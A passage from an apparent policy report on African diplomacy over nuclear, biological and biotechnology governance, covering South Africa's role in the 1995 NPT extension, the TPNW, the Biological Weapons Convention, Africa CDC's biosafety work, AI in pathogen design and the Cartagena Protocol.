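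The secrecy led to a misunderstanding. South African diplomats told foreigners that they wanted the treaty extended "in perpetuity", by which they meant an endless series of periods, each needing a vote. The Americans and Canadians did not realise that this was different from extending it "indefinitely".

On 1 April 1995, sixteen days before the conference, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled his officials at a meeting in Pretoria. Days earlier, in Cairo, foreign minister Alfred Nzo had said he preferred a limited extension. His adviser Abdul Minty, who had campaigned for decades against the apartheid government's nuclear programme, argued for a single fixed period, according to du Preez, who was there. But Minty remembers supporting indefinite extension, and Onderco and Van Wyk could find no minutes to settle the question. Mbeki said the treaty was too important to put at risk, and compared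 freedom from nuclear annihilation to a human right. South Africa would support extending the treaty indefinitely, without conditions, and propose principles for judging how well members, including the nuclear powers, met their commitments.

Goosen and du Preez had to write the first draft overnight. Goosen remembered the evening starting with the question "Well, what are we going to ask for?" The eventual list had eight points, including a treaty banning nuclear tests, a ban on producing material for bombs, smaller arsenals, more nuclear-weapon-free zones, and promises not to attack states that had no nuclear weapons.

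Much of South Africa's list was already in circulation. In July 1993 Goosen met the Canadian diplomat Sven Jurschewsky at a seminar run by the same Southampton programme that had brought South Africa into the talks on the African zone. Jurschewsky told him that Canada wanted a permanent treaty in exchange for significant concessions from the nuclear powers. Onderco and Van Wyk think the Canadians had probably considered everything on South Africa's list except the promises not to attack, which the American government had privately regarded as a possible bargaining chip since winter 1994. South Africa mainly contributed by combining the demands and presenting them from inside the Non-Aligned Movement. The bloc could have dismissed the same list more easily if it had come from Canada, a member of NATO.

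### A divided bloc and a package deal

Many non-aligned governments were heading towards a common position in favour of 25-year renewable periods. Goosen and du Preez flew to New York but failed to win them over. South Africa's dissent was still enough to prevent a common position. Onderco and Van Wyk, citing the memoirs of the chief American negotiator Thomas Graham, add that France persuaded Benin to dissent too.

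South Africa was divided too. Senior figures at its UN mission pressed the delegation to return to the bloc's position, and opponents of the new policy tried to reach Mbeki before Nzo spoke. Other African governments had little say. South Africa sent letters explaining its position to its southern African neighbours only on the day the conference opened. So this was a success for one African state, and it partly weakened a common African or non-aligned position.

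Nzo told the conference on 19 April that South Africa supported indefinite extension in principle. He opposed putting it to a vote, arguing that a narrow majority would weaken the treaty. He proposed the principles as a "yardstick" for members' conduct and asked for a stronger review process. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, invited the South Africans to draft the text. American Vice President Al Gore met only the South African and Egyptian delegations during his visit, and told his own diplomats to work closely with the South Africans.

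About 25 delegations then negotiated the principles in private, going through eleven versions by du Preez's count. In the second week of May the conference adopted three linked decisions without a vote. They strengthened the review process, set out the "Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament", and made the treaty permanent. The conference also adopted a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Egypt had negotiated separately with the United States.

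It is hard to know how a vote would have gone. Canada said it had 103 signatures in favour of indefinite extension, and German diplomats counted 101 firm supporters two weeks before the conference. But two campaign groups reviewed governments' public statements and found only 63 to 73 in favour, with about 92 undecided or preferring alternatives. Du Preez says many governments on Canada's confidential list would probably have voted the other way in public, so success was "by no means a given". Onderco and Van Wyk conclude that the extension would probably have passed even if South Africa had opposed it, but after a bitter fight that would have weakened the treaty.

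Onderco and Van Wyk are probably closer to the truth about the vote, since Canada and Germany each counted more than a hundred supporters. Du Preez also has a personal stake. But Dhanapala, who had no obvious reason to flatter South Africa, ranked its proposal as the second most important factor in the result, after members' shared determination to extend the treaty in some form. Through the proposal, the nuclear powers got broad agreement instead of a disputed majority, and in return they accepted written commitments.

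### Did South Africa give in to Washington?

Some scholars attribute South Africa's choice to American pressure, and the United States did apply pressure. In February 1995 President Clinton and Colin Powell, a recently retired American general, wrote to Nelson Mandela asking for his support. Gore wrote to Mbeki. When Mbeki visited Washington around the end of that month, Clinton told him that "permanent renewal of the NPT is my top foreign policy priority" and asked for help. A month later Mbeki overruled his diplomats in favour of permanent renewal.

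Du Preez denies the connection. He says he found no evidence of it in years of conversations with South African and American colleagues, and that Mbeki acted on his belief about human rights. He also says the letters did not directly influence the position, but by his own account they led to the Pretoria meeting at which the position changed. He writes that extending the treaty was never a focus of the joint commission that Gore and Mbeki led, but Onderco and Van Wyk report that the two men discussed the extension extensively over a private dinner and in working meetings.

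Onderco and Van Wyk are more cautious. They point out that some seventy other governments received similar American appeals, so the appeals alone can't explain why South Africa acted as it did. However, they couldn't find the South African records of Mbeki's meetings in Washington or get an interview with him. Accounts by senior South African officials at the time suggest he sympathised with Clinton's view. If there was a secret deal, South Africa did badly out of it, because American sanctions on its arms company Denel, which were also discussed on that visit, stayed in place until 1997. American lobbying probably made Mbeki more willing to accept a permanent treaty, but nothing suggests that the United States asked for the principles.

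A more damaging criticism is that South Africa helped give away the bloc's only leverage over the nuclear powers. Once the treaty was permanent, those powers would never again need the bloc's votes to extend it. Du Preez concedes that the decision "eroded the leverage built into Article X". He defends it by arguing that a 25-year extension would have come up for renewal at the review conference held in 2022, which ended in failure, so the treaty might have collapsed.

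That defence is weaker than it looks. Review conferences work by consensus, so the 2022 conference failed when Russia alone objected to the final text. Extending the treaty under Article X required only a majority, and most members would very likely have voted to keep it.

A better defence is that the non-nuclear states would have endangered themselves by carrying out their threat, because ending the NPT would have removed the legal barrier that stopped their neighbours from building bombs. Nzo said South Africa had joined because it saw the treaty as a guarantee of its security. Still, even an unlikely threat can be useful, and the American government worked hard in 1995 to remove this one permanently. Under the officials' original plan, Washington would have had to seek votes again in 2010 and 2025.

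### What became of the promises

The nuclear powers kept some of the promises and let others lapse. The warhead figures below come from the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, an annual survey by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that supports the TPNW.

| Aim in the 1995 package | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | Finished on time, but still not in force |
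| Negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons | No such treaty exists |
| Reduce nuclear arsenals | Usable warheads reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and rose to 9,745 by early 2026 |
| Encourage nuclear-weapon-free zones | Five treaties, including Pelindaba, have 105 parties |
| Consider binding promises not to attack states without nuclear weapons | All five except the United States have made one to Pelindaba's parties |
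| Support a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No zone exists |

The test ban came closest to success. By the end of 2025, 178 states had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Tonga followed in 2026 (CTBTO, the test-monitoring body, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*). But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, Russia, China and Egypt. In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

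Nuclear arsenals had been shrinking since the end of the Cold War, mainly because the United States and Russia made cuts that suited them both. The 1995 principles probably contributed little to those reductions. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, has now expired.

For a few years, the stronger review process seemed to work. In 1998 South Africa and Egypt joined Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Slovenia and Sweden in the New Agenda Coalition, a group of middle-sized states pressing for disarmament. At the 2000 review conference, the coalition negotiated directly with the five nuclear powers, and the conference president, Abdallah Baali of Algeria, kept the talks private. The nuclear powers accepted thirteen practical steps and an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which was stronger language than South Africa had obtained in 1995. Du Preez gives much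 of the credit to the American delegation's willingness to bargain and to broad support from the non-aligned states.

But neither conference set a penalty for breaking these promises. The nuclear powers had to report to review conferences and listen to criticism there, but any one of them could keep that criticism out of an agreed text. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, which Egypt had secured as a goal twenty years earlier. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

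#### The 2026 review conference

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final text for the third time running. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this had never happened before. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward for adoption.

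The five nuclear powers were a problem as well as Iran. They disagreed bitterly about arms control but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise blames both their resistance to serious disarmament talks and the war with Iran. The draft shrank from thirteen pages to eight. According to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), the remaining text would have done little more than reaffirm the treaty and the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, but members still couldn't agree on it.

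The non-nuclear states had one small success. When the United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the draft, a large majority kept it in, though the draft then failed. Afterwards the New Agenda Coalition, which still included South Africa and Egypt, said in a statement that it "would have expected to see more flexibility" from the nuclear powers. In 1995 South Africa could offer the nuclear powers votes for something they badly wanted, but in 2026 it had nothing comparable to offer. The next review conference is in 2031.

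### A treaty without the nuclear powers

By 2013, many governments had concluded that the NPT would not bring about disarmament. They began to campaign on what nuclear explosions do to people and whether any country could cope with the aftermath, and Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on these questions in 2013 and 2014. South Africa took a leading part. In April 2013 Minty, by then its ambassador in Geneva, read a statement at an NPT meeting on behalf of about 80 governments, calling for nuclear weapons never to be used again "under any circumstances". In 2016 Nigeria and South Africa were among the six countries that led the UN resolution to start negotiating a ban.

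The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) prohibits its members from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. They may not host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone else with a banned activity. Members must help victims of nuclear use or testing on their territory and clean up contaminated land.

The TPNW's bans required little new from most African states, because the Treaty of Pelindaba already imposed the main ones. The TPNW was useful to Africa mainly as a way to ask the rest of the world to accept similar limits.

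Governments adopted the TPNW on 7 July 2017, with 122 votes in favour. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2022) counts 42 African states among the 122. The other twelve did not vote, but all 54 African UN members have since expressed support for the treaty at the UN. South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, signed it on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature, and South Africa was among the first fifty parties to the treaty, which took effect on 22 January 2021.

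Voting for the treaty has proved much easier than joining it. Norwegian People's Aid recorded these African positions at the end of 2025:

| Position | African states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Joined as parties | 18 | South Africa, Nigeria, Ghana, Namibia |
| Signed but not ratified | 15 | Algeria, Angola, Tanzania, Zimbabwe |
| Support it in UN votes but have not signed | 21 | Egypt, Kenya, Ethiopia, Mauritius |

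At the end of 2025, a third of African states were parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), compared with about three-quarters of states in the Americas. Twenty-seven African states had not ratified the TPNW but had ratified the Treaty of Pelindaba, which already bans them from having nuclear weapons. Fear of giving up a nuclear option therefore can't explain much of the gap. Gabon signed the TPNW in September 2026.

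Niger's parliament unanimously approved ratification in June 2023, but a coup a month later stopped the government from depositing the papers, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Niger* page. Algeria's delay is harder to explain, because Algerians still live with contamination from the French tests. Algeria said in October 2020 that it intended to ratify "in the very near future", according to ICAN, but it was still only a signatory five years later. The treaty would make Algeria primarily responsible for helping the victims, and France, as a non-member, would have no obligations under it.

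Mauritius has a particular reason to be cautious about the TPNW. If it gained Diego Garcia with the American base still there, the treaty's bans on stationing nuclear weapons and assisting prohibited activities could make the arrangement harder to defend. Unlike Pelindaba, the TPNW has no clause that expressly lets members decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft.

By November 2026, 101 states had signed or joined the TPNW, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them. In 2025, all nine voted against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, as did most of the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

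### The first TPNW review conference

South Africa's ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presided over the treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it with a video message urging other countries to ratify the treaty, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

The members reached consensus on a political declaration and nine decisions. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. They put off creating a trust fund and did not settle how to pay for longer-term help. The declaration criticises "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*,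 2026) and calls on all other states to join. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026), the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki also saw progress on how to verify disarmament.

Mabhongo got an agreed outcome six months after Viet had failed to get one at the NPT conference. But Viet had to satisfy the United States, Russia, China and Iran, none of which belongs to the TPNW. The decision on victims could still do practical good if somebody pays for it. It is one of the few parts of the treaty that members can carry out without the consent of a nuclear power.

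### Timing, credibility and arsenals

South Africa had influence in 1995 because the nuclear powers needed a decision that spring and wanted one that nearly everyone would accept. A broker was therefore useful to them, and South Africa's diplomats were free to act as one because their country had settled its own position late and shared it with few people. In 2017 the nuclear powers needed nothing from the negotiations, so they could stay away with few consequences.

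South Africa's credibility also came from circumstances that other African states can't easily reproduce. It had built nuclear weapons and given them up, it had a new democratic government under Mandela, and it belonged to the bloc that most needed persuading. Its diplomats were beginners, so its credibility didn't come from expertise. Other African states also didn't automatically follow its lead. Egypt pursued the Middle East resolution, and several African governments preferred the fixed periods that South Africa had abandoned.

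Support for the TPNW has grown mostly among states that had no nuclear weapons to give up, while the number of opponents remained at 44 in 2025. Norwegian People's Aid argues that every new member adds to the pressure for disarmament, and that the number of parties has grown roughly as the NPT's did at the same age. But the NPT included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from the beginning. Some countries under an ally's nuclear protection attended the first two meetings of the TPNW's members as observers, but none of those opposed to the treaty came to the third, in March 2025. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal for the first time in decades.

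Norms can restrain nuclear powers even without a treaty in force. None of the five recognized nuclear powers has announced a nuclear test since 1996, although the United States accuses China of a secret one in 2020. African governments had opposed testing since the French explosions in the Sahara, and South Africa helped write the test ban into the 1995 bargain that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. African states can claim a little credit for that restraint, but only a little, because several of the powers had already stopped testing and the others were preparing to. The powers could also do without testing, whereas the TPNW would require them to give up the weapons themselves.

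## What have African states done to keep dangerous biology safe?

Biosecurity means protecting dangerous biological agents from theft, misuse and deliberate release, while biosafety means preventing accidents with them. African governments have worked on both mainly by trying to improve their own laws and laboratories. Since 2019 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, has produced a model law and laboratory standards for the whole continent, largely with foreign money. By mid-2025, eight of the union's 55 members had begun turning the model law into national legislation.

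A country with few advanced laboratories can still be the place where a dangerous outbreak starts. In May 2026, according to allAfrica (2026), at least three weeks passed between the first deaths in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the laboratory result that identified Bundibugyo, a type of Ebola. In those weeks the virus reached Kampala, the Ugandan capital, and killed 80 people, a count that probably included suspected cases. By 6 June officials were counting only confirmed cases, about 380 in Congo and 15 in Uganda, according to a BBC report reprinted in CBW Magazine's *Chemical and Biological News* (2026).

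During outbreaks, health workers collect and transport samples in a hurry, and laboratories may keep them for years. A respondent in an evaluation of Africa CDC's work said that institutions handling pathogens keep their own records: "There's no centralized national system. That makes accountability difficult." If someone steals a sample or accidentally releases it, disease can spread well beyond the country that stored the sample.

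Most African governments had few rules for keeping dangerous biology safe when Africa CDC started. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine's *Zimbabwe joins continental effort to strengthen biosafety and biosecurity legal frameworks* cites a 2019 index in which 66 percent of AU members had no biosafety policy and 81 percent had no biosecurity policy. Almost none had a system for overseeing dual-use research, which could help people or be turned into a weapon.

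### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, is the main treaty against the deliberate misuse of biology. Its parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons (United Nations, 2025). They must destroy any they have and may not help anyone else get them. Each party must also take whatever measures it needs to enforce the ban at home, so a state without laboratory laws will struggle to comply even if it doesn't want weapons.

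The BWC has no inspectors like those who check nuclear sites. Governments negotiated over a binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. Instead, parties submit annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about their biological activities. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues describe low participation and doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate.

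Forty-nine African states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but five of the eight states still outside it are also African: Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea and Somalia. Egypt and Somalia have signed but not ratified, according to UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*. The BWC had 189 parties by late 2025, including Comoros, which joined that February, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025).

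African states participate unevenly in the Biological Weapons Convention. South Africa contributes regularly and has 72 entries in CBW Events' incomplete catalogue, *South Africa and the Biological Weapons Convention*. Some other African parties have never submitted an annual declaration. In November 2025, representatives of the African parties praised governments that had recently submitted their first and urged the rest to do the same.

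African parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) met in Nairobi for their largest regional gathering so far. Kenya hosted the meeting and the UN's disarmament office organised it. It produced the non-binding Nairobi Declaration, published as African States Parties to the BWC's *Declaration by the representatives of African States Parties* (2025). The declaration was one of 44 working papers at the annual meeting of all parties that December.

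The African governments warned that annual declarations cannot show whether a state is complying. They acknowledged "the value of working towards" a verification mechanism and of legally binding measures, but they were firmer about cooperation, where they called for two mechanisms. One would help countries obtain technology and assistance for peaceful purposes, guided by the recipients' needs. The other would review new science, with experts drawn fairly from all regions.

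#### The current talks

Russia's procedural objections ended the December meeting on the day it opened. South Africa, speaking for the African parties, warned that the lack of discussion could reduce confidence in the Convention, and Côte d'Ivoire protested strongly, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). But the 49 African parties could not outvote Russia, because the talks work by consensus.

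African delegates have had some influence on the details. A Ugandan epidemiologist, Peter Babigumira Ahabwe, served as a "Friend of the Chair", helping the chair to prepare text on particular issues. When the working group on strengthening the BWC met in August 2026, Niger suggested starting with the disputed text on the cooperation mechanism. The chair agreed, and delegates spent much of the day on the two proposed mechanisms. Niger also proposed that the text describe the choice of scientific experts as "reflecting" equitable geographical representation, to make regional balance a result and not just an aspiration. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that only the United States declined to join consensus on that passage.

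By the second day of that session, delegates had provisionally accepted 90.6 percent of the draft report. But governments can drop those commitments if the whole report fails, and the session ended with only a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, African states could get the two mechanisms they called for, but there is little sign they will get binding inspections.

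### From a workshop to a model law

Africa CDC has been freer to act within Africa. It opened in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in west Africa had killed more than 11,000 people, and launched its Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative in Addis Ababa in 2019. The American non-profit NTI helped convene the first technical workshop, which brought more than fifty experts from southern Africa to Johannesburg that June.

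*Regional approach to strengthening biosafety and biosecurity systems in Africa* (Maruta, Kenfack and colleagues, 2023) describes consultations with member states that continued until 2021 and led to a plan for 2021 to 2025. Governments told Africa CDC that their laws were missing, inadequate or scattered, and recommended that it coordinate a common legal framework. Africa CDC also set up a working group of experts in each of Africa's five regions. These groups reviewed drafts and held 100 meetings over the five years, 75 of them online.

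The resulting framework is a model that governments can use to find gaps in their laws and fill them. It covers six areas:

- a lead authority for biosafety and biosecurity
- national standards
- assessment of the risks from particular agents and toxins
- rules for laboratories that handle them
- training for staff
- transfer, storage and disposal

According to Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*, 84 percent of AU members took part in at least one stage of drafting the framework. The AU committee of health ministers adopted it in June 2022, the heads of state recognised it in July, and the justice committee endorsed it in November. None of these steps changed the law in any member state.

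National adoption has been slow, and the published figures conflict. *SIMBA driving force to advance continental biosafety and biosecurity*, from the Global Partnership, a coalition of donor governments, reports 12 states adopting the framework. Masuku (2025), a presentation by the initiative's programme lead, lists domestication (writing the framework into national law) as "done in 7 countries". The evaluators counted eight states that had formally started and seven with a roadmap, but only two with a finished plan. The evaluators' figures are more credible because they separate these stages, while the other two sources probably count countries that had only begun.

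Mutesi, Maruta and colleagues, in *Domestication of the African regional biosafety and biosecurity legislative framework*, name Zambia, Botswana, Lesotho and Sierra Leone as the first four countries to start bringing the framework into national law. Zimbabwe's experience helps explain the delays. It asked Africa CDC for help in 2023, and early the next year lawyers from parliament and the health, agriculture and defence ministries reviewed the existing statutes and found responsibilities scattered across several ministries. The government then set up a task force and drafted a plan to combine the rules in a single legal instrument, which still needed approval from the cabinet or the president. In other countries, the work stalled because ministries could not agree on which should lead. Africa CDC also waited for governments to ask for help, which the evaluators called "a major limitation".

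### Certified laboratories and trained staff

Africa CDC also created a certificate for laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents. A laboratory first checks itself against a list of minimum standards, then applies. Assessors spend about two days examining its documents, equipment and procedures, and award up to five stars. The Uganda Virus Research Institute was the first to pass. The Noguchi institute in Ghana got three stars, partly because its floor had joints. It received a fourth after showing that the joints were part of a Japanese design to withstand earthquakes. Some assessors said two days was too short for a high-containment laboratory.

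The table shows how the main targets compare with what the evaluators found in 2025.

| Aim of the 2021–2025 plan | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States given training and help with legal drafting | 10 | 8 |
| States with a roadmap for domestication | 12 | 7 |
| States with a finished domestication plan | 12 | 2 |
| High-risk laboratories certified | 15 | 4 |
| Laboratories given infrastructure upgrades | 10 | None |
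| Dedicated staff at Africa CDC | 5 | 2 |

Even the figure of four laboratories is uncertain, because a summary in the same evaluation lists three as certified and a fourth as only assessed. But the standards have been used beyond these laboratories. An Ethiopian respondent reported that the country had adapted the checklist for lower-containment laboratories and certified 16 of them. Africa CDC has also trained 45 assessors from 21 countries, so African governments no longer have to rely entirely on outsiders to judge their laboratories.

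Training went faster. By mid-2025, 315 people had completed the first level of a professional certificate, and 45 had started the second. When Africa CDC launched its next five-year strategy in 2026, it said more than 650 people had been trained and certified since 2022 (Ngailo, 2026, *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security*). But nobody had formally measured the effect on laboratories. A member of the committee that oversees the certificates told the evaluators, "We know we have trained people, but whether they have improved, we cannot tell."

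African governments report more progress on laboratory safety than outside evaluations show. In the governments' own reports, the number of states with at least a middling laboratory safety system rose from 16 in 2021 to 29 in 2025. In evaluations involving outside experts and the World Health Organization, the number scoring at least 3 out of 5 for both biosafety and biosecurity rose only from three to five. The target on both measures was all 55 states. The outside evaluations are voluntary and infrequent, so some of their scores may be out of date, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on the governments' own scores.

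Some of the work has probably helped during outbreaks. Respondents credited it with safer transport of samples, and one said their country had detected two Marburg outbreaks itself. But other programmes were supporting the same laboratories, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from Africa CDC.

### Who paid and who chose?

Foreign governments and organisations paid for most of this. ASLM's *Africa charts new biosafety and biosecurity strategy to tackle cross border threats* lists the main supporters of the first plan as Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, NTI and the World Bank. Canada also provided much of the money for SIMBA, the Global Partnership's African biosecurity programme, which helps carry out Africa CDC's plan. Attendance at the BWC talks also depends partly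 on donors. In August 2026, Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the EU paid for 33 experts from developing countries to take part.

Critics can reasonably call this donor-led compliance. The initiative's stated goal is to help African states meet international requirements, including the BWC and a UN Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Two of its main funders are defence or weapons programmes. The Johannesburg workshop, which NTI helped convene, already aimed at a continent-wide framework on dangerous pathogens and related laws, so the later consultations may partly have confirmed an existing priority.

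Many countries asked for help with their national laboratories, but Africa CDC had no money for buildings. Laboratory staff learned standards that their facilities could not always meet. Some of the regional experts were unpaid volunteers, and one explained that without formal backing "we just wait for when a meeting is funded". NTI and other outside organisations also help to measure progress. GHS Index's *Africa Index Team* lists NTI, Brown University's Pandemic Center, Economist Enterprise and the Science for Africa Foundation as leaders of a new index of African health security. Only the Science for Africa Foundation is pan-African, though a mostly African reference group advises the four organisations.

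Supporters reply that the money built an African institution that can set standards for the continent. Governments helped to write the model law, and AU ministers approved it. A manager at Noguchi said the institute had no standard of its own to follow until Africa CDC supplied one. The West African bloc ECOWAS has begun citing the framework in its guidance. An international partner told the evaluators that Africa CDC's role gave outside groups, such as the vaccine funder CEPI, clearer ways to coordinate with the continent. Wessam Mankoula, who directs Africa CDC's northern region, argues in ASLM's *Africa CDC concludes North Africa regional consultative meeting* that Africa must lead global biosafety discussions as well as take part in them.

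Donors strongly influenced what got done, but a model law from donors would not have had the same standing as one that African ministers approved. Africa CDC can now write a standard that governments and laboratories across the continent recognise. It can't make governments adopt the standard or pay for it, and so far few have done either.

Dependence on donors became riskier in 2025, when the United States closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency. USAID was not among the named supporters of Africa CDC's plan, so the effect on this work is unclear. Other donors were still active in early 2026. Global Partnership's *SIMBA project updates April 2026* (2026) describes EU-funded workshops that January for experts from eight African countries, and the head of Canada's programme spoke at the launch of the new strategy. The strategy's priorities include sustainable financing and national ownership.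 Only a few countries now have a budget line for biosafety and biosecurity.

### AI and the design of pathogens

AI could make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen. Some AI tools propose new proteins or genetic sequences, and a user can order the DNA for such a sequence from a company. In August 2026 the chair of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group cited recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

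African bodies have only started to respond. NTI's *Risky Business*, written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, found that 27 percent of 141 countries in the global South had a national AI strategy and that none of the strategies addressed biosecurity. The AU's draft AI policy didn't address it either. The later Nairobi Declaration warned that new science could lower the scientific and financial barriers to making biological weapons, but did not mention AI. Weeks later, the United States held an event in Geneva on its proposal to use AI in verifying compliance with the BWC.

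Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, found the same gap in newer documents. The team, most of whose members work in Africa, reviewed AI policies from countries including South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia. These policies cover economic growth, ethics and personal data, but not the use of AI to design pathogens. Africa CDC's laboratory certificates don't cover it either. Assessors can check equipment such as freezers and air filters, but they could miss design work, which a researcher may do on a server in another country. The study reviewed only selected policy documents, so it can't show how often African scientists use AI tools for biological design or whether any have misused them.

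Africa CDC has acknowledged the problem. The 2025 evaluation recommended regional consultations on AI in biotechnology, tools for assessing the risks, and guidance for scientists. The strategy for 2026 to 2030 includes AI and "cyber-biosecurity", the security of biological data and computer-controlled laboratories. But according to Masisi and colleagues, there is still no certified training for auditing AI-assisted biological design.

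One set of proposals includes adding AI to the reviews that biosafety committees already carry out, training those committees, and setting basic expectations for DNA screening, in which companies check orders for dangerous sequences before making the DNA. Screening is probably the most practical of these ideas because it applies whichever AI model a customer used. An African government could require laboratories on its territory to buy only from companies that screen. It would still need someone to enforce the rule, and many governments haven't decided which ministry is in charge of biosecurity.

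Domestic rules would do little about the models themselves, so NTI urges governments in the global South to press for risk assessments and regulation in the countries where companies develop AI. It also warns that rules based on the computing power used in training could miss small biological models that are just as dangerous. The proposed BWC science mechanism would give African experts one place to raise these concerns, but it would only advise governments.

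## What did African states gain by bargaining over pathogens and modified crops?

African governments have twice bargained over biotechnology owned by foreign companies. In the 1990s, African states had farms and food markets where these companies might want to sell genetically modified crops. More recently, African states have had samples of the viruses that companies need to make vaccines.

The crop talks led to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which has given importing countries a legal right to refuse modified seed since 2003. The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, which came out of the vaccine talks, promises WHO a fixed share of vaccines to distribute, with particular attention to developing countries. It isn't in force because governments are still arguing about how the exchange of pathogen samples for vaccines would work. African states have so far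 gained more from controlling access to their markets than from controlling an input such as pathogen samples, and they could try either approach with frontier AI.

### The African draft on modified crops

A living modified organism is a living thing with a new combination of genes made by modern biotechnology. A modified maize kernel counts because it can sprout, but flour milled from it does not. By 1999 American farmers were planting modified seed on about half their soybean land. Few African governments had laws on such seed or enough scientists to test it. Some also worried that modified crops would cross with local varieties or make farmers dependent on foreign seed companies.

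In 1996 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 UN treaty, began negotiating rules for trade in living modified organisms. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, a botanist who ran Ethiopia's environmental protection authority, led the African Group. The Group proposed a complete draft early in the talks, which gave other governments an African text to respond to. The draft required an importing country's consent before such organisms crossed its border, let governments consider the effects on farmers' livelihoods, and included rules on who must pay for damage. Tewolde also became spokesman for most other developing countries.

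Their main opponents were the Miami Group, six farm exporters (the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay). The United States had never ratified the 1992 convention, so it couldn't join the protocol, but it negotiated through the group. The exporters wanted to keep bulk grain out of the consent rule and to stop the protocol from overriding trade law. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed over these issues in February 1999. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

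It is hard to say how much of the result the African Group caused, because the European Union also wanted cautious rules and exporters had far more to lose in Europe, where shoppers were turning against modified food. But Tewolde's coalition made advance consent part of the talks from the start and kept it there.

### What importing countries can refuse

The protocol's central rule is called advance informed agreement. It applies the first time an exporter sends a particular living modified organism to a country for release into the environment, which mostly means seed for planting. The procedure has four steps:

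- The exporter notifies the importing government in writing and describes the organism and its risks.
- The government acknowledges the notice within 90 days.
- It assesses the risks, and can require the exporter to do the assessment and pay for it.
- It decides within 270 days of the notice whether to approve the import, attach conditions, refuse it or ask for more time.

If the government misses a deadline, its silence does not count as consent, which matters to a ministry with few biologists and many applications. A government can also refuse an import when the science is uncertain, as long as it is trying to avoid possible harm to biodiversity or human health. It can take some account of social and economic effects if it respects its other international obligations.

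The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina have never joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. An American company selling seed in Ethiopia must still comply with Ethiopian law, because Ethiopia enforces that law at its own border. The nuclear promises attached to the Treaty of Pelindaba, by contrast, bind an outside power only if it ratifies them.

### Grain and liability

The African Group lost on bulk grain, which makes up most of the trade in living modified organisms. Shipments for food, animal feed or processing don't need the importing country's advance informed agreement. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must post the decision in an online database within 15 days, and importing countries can then restrict the crop under their own laws. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will assess a crop before first importing it.

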